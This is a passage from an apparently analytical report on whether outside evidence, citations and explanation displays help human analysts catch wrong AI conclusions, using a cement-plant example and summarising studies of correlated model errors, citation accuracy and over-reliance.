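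This 60% and the 50% in the plant example measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had missed, whereas the analyst wants to know what share of the first source's errors the second repeats, counted out of all those errors, including the ones where the second source is right. Kim and colleagues' measure wouldn't work for questions with only two possible answers, because two models that are both wrong must agree.

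Another result in the paper allows a rough conversion. The two models agreed on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed, or 24 out of every 100. Since they agree on 60% of the questions they both miss, both must have missed about 40 of those 100. If the two were equally accurate, each missed another 30 alone, which makes 70 errors apiece. The second model therefore repeated 24 of the first one's 70 errors, or about a third. The conversion is rough because it treats averages over many pairs as if they described one typical pair, but a third is still far above what b would be for an accurate source with independent errors.

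Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked their mistakes as correct whenever it made the same ones.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Consider only false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each of two models wrongly accepts. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

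FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

For example, suppose two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of false claims, and the weaker model exposes 90% of the stronger one's errors by disagreeing. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and the weaker model exposes only about half of the stronger one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations close to that, 0.25 using the models' answers and 0.28 using estimates from their internal activity.

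In tests of 15 models on five datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families is often recommended. With one method of reading internal activity, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so an agency would do better to measure it for the pair it plans to use than to assume that models from two companies are independent.

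Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that analysts can run without knowing the correct answer. An analyst could ask two models separately whether each of two statements is true: "the plant is operating" and "the plant is idle". If both models accept both statements, both are certainly wrong about one of them. The rate of such contradictions sets a minimum for shared error. But if the plant is idle and both models accept only "operating", their answers look like agreement on the truth. Models that seldom contradict themselves can therefore share many errors that this check misses.

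### More models, few additional votes

Adding a third model, or a ninth, helps less than the numbers suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

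n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, which gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent models would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority answer was wrong on 28% of all questions, but it was much weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations would have been.

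Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the models still had only about 2.7 effective votes on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli's panel included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models might differ, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that better models won't automatically be more independent.

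*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar number when labeling products for online shopping. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts had about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any one of them. A panel can therefore improve accuracy even when the number of models that agree exaggerates the strength of the evidence, though in Kohli's experiment the best single model matched or beat the panel.

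The two studies also differ on how much it helps to use models from different families. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a gap of only 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies.

### Whether both records describe the same thing

A source with independent errors is of little use if it covers something other than what the model concluded about. A cement plant can grind clinker bought elsewhere while its own kiln is idle, so a trade directory might correctly list the plant as operating when the kiln isn't. If the directory lists every licensed plant as operating, it would agree with a conclusion that the kiln is operating whether that conclusion was right or wrong. Both a and b would be 1, and agreement would leave the odds at 4 to 1.

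Differences in date or place cause similar trouble. If the wagon count covers March and the image dates from April, the plant may have stopped in between, and both records would be correct. The siding may also serve a quarry next door. If each thermal reading covers several hundred metres of ground, the heat may come from the quarry's machinery. In all these cases, the panel could display two accurate records and still give the analyst a false confirmation or a false alarm.

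Gurney, Aslam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions*, document a mismatch of this kind. They compared Climate TRACE's emissions estimates for 1,791 US power stations with Vulcan's. Climate TRACE had used satellite images and machine learning for only 65 of them. For the other 1,726, it had multiplied the station's maximum output by an emission rate and a capacity factor, which is the share of maximum output that a station generates. The capacity factor was a national average for the type of fuel, so the estimate contained no observation of what that station had done, and a station that stood idle all year could be assigned the emissions of an average one.

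| 2019 | Average capacity factor | Satellite and machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Stations compared | 1,726 | 65 |
| Difference in total emissions | −14.0% | −5.8% |
| Stations within 20% of Vulcan | 151 (8.7%) | 28 (43.1%) |

The totals are fairly close because overestimates at some stations cancel underestimates at others. This is good enough for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the figure for any one plant is accurate. Even among the stations with satellite-based estimates, fewer than half came within 20%. These figures describe the data available in 2024, and a later release may be more accurate. Any dataset that fills its gaps with averages will still have the same problem unless the panel marks which figures are observations.

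Gurney and colleagues also had to match stations across the two datasets without a common identifier. They paired stations within 50 metres of each other, which gave 2,109 pairs, then removed those whose names were too different, which left 1,791. An automated panel has to make the same kind of match for every comparison. If it picks the wrong station, the resulting agreement or disagreement is not evidence about the model's conclusion, and the analyst may see no sign of the mistake.

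### Missing records and faulty references

Analysts can easily read too much into a missing record, because its weight as evidence depends on how often the source misses real activity. Suppose the freight log shows no wagons leaving the cement plant, and idle plants never ship anything. If the log misses only 5% of operating plants, the odds that "operating" is right fall from 4 to 1 to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 to 1, a probability of 17%. But if it misses 40%, perhaps because many plants send their cement by road, the odds fall only to 1.6 to 1, a probability of 62%. An analyst can't tell from the empty log alone which rate applies. Lancellotti and colleagues note that global emissions data collected through surveys have omitted entire countries, most often those with low or middle incomes, so gaps may be concentrated where an analyst has few other sources.

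The outside source may also be wrong. In the left-hand column of the first table, it disagrees with 26 of the system's conclusions, 8 of which are right. Rejecting every conclusion that an outside source contradicts would discard those 8. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 language models to a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked as wrong. On six of the seven, the key was mistaken or the question had more than one right answer.

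When nearly all models disagree with a reference, that can therefore be a reason to check the reference. Bradley adds that this is exceptional and that the key was right in most cases. There were also 160 questions that all 37 models missed, and on most of those they didn't converge on one answer. When a model and a reference disagree, at least one of them is wrong or they describe different things, and an analyst needs further evidence to find out which.

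### When the system chooses its own evidence

In the examples so far, the agency chose the freight log or thermal record in advance. If the system under review instead searches for outside documents and selects which ones to display, their agreement with its conclusion is much weaker evidence, even if every document is genuine and independent.

Suppose ten documents mention an idle plant, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is operating. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A system that wrongly concludes "operating" and displays whatever supports that conclusion will find a supporting document about 65% of the time. If the plant really is operating, and each document has a 90% chance of suggesting so, the system will almost always find one. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the plant is operating by only 1/0.65, from 4:1 to about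 6:1, which raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.86. Agreement from a single document chosen in advance would raise it to 0.97. With thirty documents to choose from, agreement raises it to only 0.81.

The documents left off the screen may be the important ones. If the analyst saw all ten documents, and nine described an idle plant, the odds would fall to almost zero. This selection can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that has already classified the plant as operating may search for "plant restart" and find mostly articles about restarts.

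To keep a system from selecting sources because they agree with its conclusion, an agency can choose the outside sources and search terms before the system reaches that conclusion. If the agency can't do that, the panel can at least list every relevant document the system found, including those that contradict the conclusion. Checking only the displayed citation wouldn't help, because the cited passage can support the conclusion even when the other nine passages the system found don't.

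## Whether people given outside evidence catch more wrong conclusions

An outside source, like an attribution map, can expose a wrong conclusion only if the reviewer notices what it shows and acts on it. Researchers have tested this mostly by showing paid online participants an AI's answer to a factual question beside text passages from Wikipedia or the web. Very little of the evidence concerns structured data such as a freight log or a second sensor's readings, so applying the results to the cement plant requires some extrapolation.

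### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online participants whether individual sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking as correct.

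They also built an AI fact-checker that breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains how they bear on each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict, using the share of valid runs that agreed with it as a confidence score. The fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average participant working alone.

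People could therefore add little on most sentences. The exception was 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right about only 60.5% of these, and a majority vote of unaided participants was nearly 11 percentage points more accurate. So the researchers wanted to know what kind of help would make people even more accurate on these hard cases.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged the sentences. One group had no help from the AI. The others saw different parts of its output, from search results alone to a full display with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The table shows how often three of the groups were right.

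| Shown with the sentence | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy across the 280 sentences. Nearly all of the gain came from sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. On the roughly 111 sentences it got wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher with the quotations, a difference that could easily be chance. At these rates, a participant would get 71 of those sentences right with the quotations and 68 unaided. The evidence did no detectable harm, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped people catch errors.

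Adding the reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the fact-checker was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. This over-reliance was statistically significant. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. Search results alone made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them. Showing two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", also made no difference.

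Two features of the experiment matter to anyone copying its design. First, the people who saw only quotations never saw the fact-checker's verdict, so they had nothing to defer to. Users of a panel that prints "operating, 0.91" above a freight record might behave more like the third group. Second, everyone could search the web, including the group without help, so the experiment measured the benefit of having evidence already on the screen. An analyst who couldn't otherwise get the thermal record might gain more from seeing it.

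Jain and colleagues also sorted their results by whether the fact-checker was right, not by whether Gemini's sentence was true, so the figures don't show how many of Gemini's false statements people caught.

An older, smaller experiment showed a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw only the claim, some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation based on those paragraphs.

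| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |

The paragraphs and the explanation look equally good in the last column, and the explanation was faster to use, taking people 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people who had neither. A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. They relied less on ChatGPT when it was wrong than the explanation group, but were no more accurate overall than people who had only the paragraphs.

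In this study too, the people who read evidence saw no AI verdict. Their advantage where ChatGPT was wrong (54% against 49%) is too small to trust with 16 people in each group. Both studies suggest a slight improvement in catching errors, but neither establishes one.

One possible reason for the small gain is that the material that misled the AI also misled the people. How often this happens depends on why the AI went wrong. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced an AI fact-checker's mistakes through each stage of its work. In one set of claims, the fact-checker made 62 errors where evidence existed, and it had the complete reference evidence for 56 of them. A careful reader of the same documents could in principle have caught those 56. On AVeriTeC, a set of claims from real fact-checking organisations, only 20 errors occurred with complete evidence. In 37 cases the evidence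 wasn't in the collection, and in 28 the system failed to retrieve it. A panel showing what the system had found would have been little help in those 65 cases.

### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, many of whom had by then done a lot of fact-checking. Without help, they correctly judged 74.1% of the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop.

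This also casts some doubt on the paper's best overall result. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and unaided people decided the rest, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people were given quotations. But some of these people had taken part in earlier rounds, and in the later wave practised people reached 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

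Paying people for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance either. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong, unaided people offered the bonus scored 67.1%, compared with 61.4% for those without it. Among people offered the bonus, those who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided.

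Professional analysts are presumably closer to the practised group than to the beginners, so a panel of quotations may help them less. But the practised participants could find similar web pages themselves in a minute or two, and experience doesn't give an analyst the same access to records such as a railway's freight log.

### Links that people have to open

Most products show the AI's answer with links beneath it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system whose answers the researchers had prepared. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once.

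The questions were hard. In a pilot, fewer than half of the people had known the answer to any given one.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer. Sources helped in both columns, raising the error detection rate by 10 points when there was no explanation. Most of that gain disappeared when an explanation was also shown. The result for sources alone is more favourable than the DeepMind result, because people caught more errors even with the AI's answer on the screen.

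Theta was wrong half the time, which is unusual for a system in use. If it had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have been right slightly more often than those with sources (66.0% versus 65.1%). People with sources would still have caught nearly twice as many errors.

The links had this effect even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and only 45 opened at least one source on all four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people answering questions without links.

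Reading the sources may not explain the difference between 24.2% and 37.0%, because participants chose whether to click. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, or may already have doubted the answer. Kim and colleagues checked that the sources were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate. Even so, people who opened one accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

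Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, so people could catch an error without leaving the page. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 16.7% when it didn't, so they accepted most wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three questions, so those questions may have been easier.

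### Evidence inside the interface

If people don't open links, a designer can put the documents in the panel. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this with 208 crowdworkers, who each reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants could click boxes on the same screen to reveal two documents. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

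Participants could either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, but this did not significantly change how often they relied on the AI. In contrast, Kim et al. and Si et al. found that explanations increased over-reliance.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence makes people more critical of what the AI writes. Their experiment is consistent with this but can't show it, because every group had the documents. Their participants declined 64% of wrong verdicts, but it wouldn't be fair to compare this with the 32% in Kim and colleagues' study. The claims were different, half of the verdicts had a displayed certainty below 50%, and choosing "do more research" is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

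The clearest finding is that people opened evidence that was one click away, but opened less of it when they had a written explanation. Participants without an explanation were likely to open all the documents (83%), compared with 55% to 57% for those who had one. The researchers had also left out the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible. Analysts might likewise trust a column of freight figures more than it deserves.

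An interface can also reduce over-reliance without any outside evidence. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from a language model on law school admission questions and on the number of beans in a jar. Some saw a warning that the model could be wrong, some saw its uncertain words highlighted, and some got hints instead of an answer. People followed bad advice less often, but generally followed good advice less often too. Only the warning helped them tell the two apart, and only on the law school questions. Sources were more useful in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because people who saw them accepted right answers more often and wrong ones less often.

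### Whether the citations support the claims

The sources in that experiment were unusually reliable. In ordinary use, an analyst may open a cited source and find that it doesn't support the sentence citing it.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two measures of this problem. Citation accuracy is the share of a system's citations that support the statements they accompany. Citation thoroughness starts from all the cases in which one of the sources supports a statement, and asks what share of them the system cited:

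citation accuracy = supporting citations / all citations

citation thoroughness = supporting citations / all supporting pairs of source and statement

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, of which four support their statements, so accuracy is 4/7. The sources could have supported statements in ten places, so thoroughness is 4/10. Both scores measure support, so a system can score perfectly on both while citing sources that are wrong or leaving out sources that contradict its answer.

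Recent audits have found many citations to real documents that don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical research questions to three models with downloadable weights and checked 4,649 of their citations to real documents. The cited document fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. The other 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI grader put that share at 10.6%. The claim was fully supported in 41.2% of citations from DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of the total, and in 29.8% of those from Qwen3.6.

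Commercial research tools have done better on some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two benchmarks. In one, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used tasks from real users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These figures probably differ from those for the biomedical questions as much because of task difficulty and grading strictness as because of the models.

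*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on long research reports and found that the links nearly always worked and led to relevant pages. The models did worse on factual support, which was the weakest of the three measures for every provider and declined further as the models searched more deeply. An analyst who opens a link and checks only that the page is about the right cement plant has confirmed that the link works and is relevant, but not that the page supports the summary's claim.

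An analyst who finds a bad citation can't infer much about the conclusion, either. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, although its test couldn't rule one out. If the two are unrelated, a faulty citation isn't a reason to reject the answer.

### Citations that nobody reads

Citations can also make people more confident in an answer even if they don't read them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomized experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-generated search answers on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated how much they trusted them. Adding reference links raised trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken or invented.

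Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a slightly different result. They had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and for some people the citations were random web addresses taken from other participants' questions. On average, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones.

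Participants could see a citation's address by holding the mouse over its number, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Answers whose random citations they had checked got an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So a quick look was enough to cancel the trust an irrelevant citation added. However, an address from a stranger's question is easy to recognise as irrelevant, and the invalid links in Li and Aral's experiment may have looked more plausible.

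*Search Arena* (2025), which collected people's choices between pairs of AI search answers, also found that a citation's relevance mattered little. Supporting citations raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the paper's statistical scale, and irrelevant ones raised it by 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, although a reader who opened one should have thought less of the answer.

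Researchers judging answers about science seem harder to impress with extra citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between pairs of answers, with access to the cited papers. Answers with one standard deviation more citations were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while answers that drew on a wider range of sources were 1.8 points more likely to be chosen. In a second, much smaller dataset, researchers also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

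These effects are small, but they suggest that not everyone is drawn to sheer numbers. An intelligence analyst reading about her own subject is probably more like these researchers than like the users of a public search tool. But all four studies measured trust or preference, and none counted how many false statements people caught.

### Images, maps and tables

Reviewers in these experiments had no second sensor, reference map or independent table of measurements to compare with an AI's conclusion. Direct trials of such evidence seem to be rare, and the closest studies each lack something important.

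*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images via Online Resources* (2021) gave participants related images and text from the web and asked them whether 100 photographs matched their captions. Participants were right 81.0% of the time and caught 79.5% of the false pairings. In an earlier study without such evidence, people were right 65.6% of the time and caught 35% of the false pairings.

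A rise from 35% to 79.5% is far larger than anything in the experiments on text. But the two figures come from separate studies, so differences between the participants or the pictures may explain part of it. The evidence could also be unusually decisive, because finding the same photograph with its original caption nearly settles the question. A freight log can seldom settle a question about a cement plant as clearly. The participants also had no AI conclusion to resist.

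*Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025) describes a field study in Wisconsin in which an environmental group verified an AI's detections of possible manure spreading on winter fields in satellite images. At first, the verifiers received only the winter image. After they gave feedback, the researchers put a summer image and a map beside it. These additions were meant to help verifiers recognise landmarks and find the site, although the display resembled a cross-source comparison. The study didn't test whether verifiers caught more false detections with the additions.

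Two studies of data analysis come closer to structured data. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) recorded 52 attempts to determine whether an AI-generated analysis contained an error, and participants reached a decision in 49 of them. Every participant could inspect both the data and the AI's procedure, so the study can't show how much either one helped.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed beginners making charts with a conversational AI and counted only three attempts to verify the data in 60 sessions. It recommends that software put an independently calculated view beside each chart, such as summary figures taken straight from the source data, and make any disagreement easy to see. Claude sometimes did part of this by placing summary statistics next to its charts, which made mismatches easier to spot. The recommendation is sensible for people who won't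 start checking on their own, but the study didn't test whether they would notice a mismatch.

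## How analysts check AI results in practice

Analysts review many AI conclusions in a row, most of them right, and must decide how much time to spend on each. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied how people catch errors under these conditions. Its researchers were interested in nuclear safeguards, the inspections and monitoring meant to keep countries from diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

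### Boxes around suspected targets

*Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues) describes two search tasks, and *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of the first. Online participants looked at 120 images, each with ten letter-like shapes on a cloudy grey background, and said whether any shape was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. A simulated detector drew a blue box around the shape it had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so they could set the detector's accuracy anywhere from 50% to 95%.

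People working without boxes were right 79% of the time, or 80% in the later paper. With boxes, they were right 87% of the time when the detector was right about half the images, and 97% when it was right about 95%. Even a poor detector seems to help, because a correct box saves people from having to search the image. But part of the first gain may have come from differences between the participants, since those with boxes had a qualification for good past work on the platform that those without boxes didn't need.

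The detector could raise a false alarm by boxing the wrong shape in an image with no T, miss a T by leaving it unmarked, or make both errors in one image. People caught far more of the false alarms than the misses.

| Detector's accuracy | False alarms caught | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

A box shows people where to look. To expose a false alarm, a person has to examine one shape, but to find an unmarked T she may have to examine all ten, and nothing on the screen prompts her to start. People working without any boxes found about 74% of the targets, so when the detector missed a target, the absence of a box seems to have made people worse at finding it.

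Response times suggest that people missed the two kinds of error for different reasons. Those who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't checked inside the box. Those who missed an unmarked T took about as long as those who found it, so many of them seem to have looked for it without finding it. More careful checking would prevent the first mistake, but not always the second.

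Gastelum and colleagues concluded that people catch fewer errors as a detector becomes more accurate. The bottom row of the table fits this, but its rates are noisy because each person saw only four errors of each kind. Matzen and colleagues' later experiments, which used less experienced workers, gave mixed results. In one, the decline wasn't statistically significant when all the detector's errors were of a single type. In others, people caught more false alarms with a 90% accurate detector than with a less accurate one. The gap between false alarms and misses is better established, because it appeared in every experiment.

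These boxes show where the model has found a target, which is part of its conclusion, so they are not attribution maps. Gastelum (2020) also tested heat maps in the letter task, but those showed simulated detections too. Displays drawn on the image generally helped people more than a histogram or text beside it. Some of these findings probably apply to attribution maps, since colour also draws the eye. An analyst whose map highlights the cement plant's chimney will look at the chimney and may overlook a collapsed conveyor in an uncoloured corner.

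The second task was closer to safeguards work. People searched photographs for hyperboloid cooling towers, the wide, curved kind found at many power stations. Some photographs instead showed smokestacks, windmills or plumes of steam. The simulated detector was right 80% of the time. Online participants did worse with a wrong output than with no help. Compared with having no help, a few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia did no worse with wrong outputs and better with correct ones.

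This is encouraging for professional analysts, but the expert group was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Gastelum and colleagues also expect experts to behave more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment. A cement specialist who has never seen a particular kiln design might accept a wrong mark that she would reject at a familiar plant.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting detectors to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, since people can check a marked object more easily than they can find an unmarked one. This makes sense when a colleague can help dismiss doubtful detections. But Matzen and colleagues cite work in which frequent false alarms hurt performance more than misses did, because people had to evaluate every alert.

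### Explanations shown to people at work

The Sandia team ran a separate experiment on the quality of explanations, but its overview of the safeguards work gives no result for it. Some of the same researchers also helped test explanations with people who decide whether documents contain classified information. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) gave 14 of these reviewers 24 short passages, two-thirds of them classified. Half the passages came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none.

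One machine-learning system displayed its verdict with a score, a list of terms and highlighting in the text. When it wrongly labeled a classified passage "unclassified", reviewers' detection rate for classified material was 25% lower than when they worked unaided. (The researchers withheld the actual rates for security reasons, but a drop of this size would take a rate of 80% to 60%, for example.) A second, rule-based system gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation, and detection didn't fall significantly.

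Stites and colleagues suspect that reviewers treated the extra material as extra evidence. That is plausible, but the study had 14 participants and the two displays differed in other ways, so a significant result for one display and not the other doesn't establish that the explanation caused the harm. The researchers also created the wrong suggestions artificially, by changing the verdict and keeping the terms and highlighting that had accompanied the correct one. A reviewer could have noticed that the highlighted terms didn't fit the verdict, but such a mismatch may be rare when a real model errs.

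In a second experiment, seven reviewers read full documents of up to 113 pages with an interactive version of the classification rules. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut reading time by 42%. Wrong suggestions changed accuracy by +14%, with a confidence interval from −85% to +113%, so the experiment can't show whether they did harm. The reviewers were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" verdict than when they correctly rejected one. If this holds more widely, analysts who seek a second opinion only when they feel unsure will miss many of the errors they have accepted.

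*Sage Advice?* (Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for SHAP bars in a larger experiment with the general public. In it, 200 online participants sorted 80 emails into spam and legitimate mail while seeing a model's prediction. Sometimes they also saw the importance of three or seven features, as a graph or a table. None of these displays improved overall accuracy. When the model missed a spam email, participants were more likely to agree with it when they saw more features, especially in the group whose model was right 88% of the time. Here too, the researchers created the errors by reversing the model's verdict without changing the features or their importance.

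The closest test of an explainability panel with working analysts comes from fraud detection. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes the interface. Fraud analysts saw a transaction's details, a model's score and an explanation of the score, then approved or declined the transaction. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods improved the analysts' performance. An earlier study of the same task had reached a more favourable conclusion under less realistic conditions. The analysts reviewed transactions rather than satellite images, but they were professionals and the explanations came from real attribution methods.

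### How data analysts find a fault

These experiments count errors but show little about how analysts find them. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* recorded how 22 participants checked AI-written answers to questions such as how many products customers had returned. The participants worked at a large software company and had data analysis experience, though many were programme managers or engineers by title. They could read the AI's explanation and code, and open the original data, the intermediate tables and the result.

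In 41 of the 52 attempts, participants began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They often used the data at this stage too, but mainly to follow the steps. Once they suspected a fault, they turned more to the data and asked whether the figures made sense. On 17 of the 31 occasions when someone had noticed a problem but not yet confirmed it, the person focused on the data next.

People usually noticed an error when a result contradicted something they already knew or could see elsewhere. One participant saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another thought 2,800 flights in a day was too many. A third found products branded "Nivea Men" in the original table and realised the AI had counted only "Nivea". Others checked whether percentages added up to 100, or compared the number of rows before and after a step.

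The AI's explanation and code could also wrongly reassure people. One participant used them to work out what the result should look like, then accepted the result because it matched. But the AI had made the same mistake throughout, counting units returned when the question was about distinct products. Another participant was sceptical of a result table until the explanation and code seemed to agree with it. An analyst at the cement plant could make the same mistake if she read that the model relied on a plume, found the plume in the image, and took this as confirmation that the kiln was running.

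To avoid this, she could write down what she expects to see at a working plant before reading the panel. The study doesn't show how often this would catch errors, because it didn't compare groups. Its participants were also probably more alert than usual. The tutorial had shown them an AI mistake, 39 of the 52 attempts involved a faulty analysis, and the researchers encouraged them to work at their own pace and think aloud.

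### Intelligence analysts

Two studies involved intelligence analysts, though neither tested an explainability panel. In *SMARTBOOK*, Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten analysts with government or military experience while designing a system that drafts situation reports from news articles. Eight said they would judge an AI's reliability much as they judge a colleague's, by whether it gave dependable information, transparent reasoning and verifiable facts. Six were content to supervise it as they would a junior colleague. In later design sessions, analysts also wanted to trace claims to their sources.

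These are preferences, and reviewers in other experiments have liked displays that didn't help them. In a separate test, an expert analyst edited the system's summaries, removing less than 2.5% of the text and mostly working on adding evidence. Gangi Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the drafts were mostly accurate. The amount removed can't measure how well an analyst catches errors, because an editor who overlooks a false statement also leaves it in.

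The other study, conducted in 2024, tested training. Thirty-two US government intelligence analysts judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson from an expert. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the improvement came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points.

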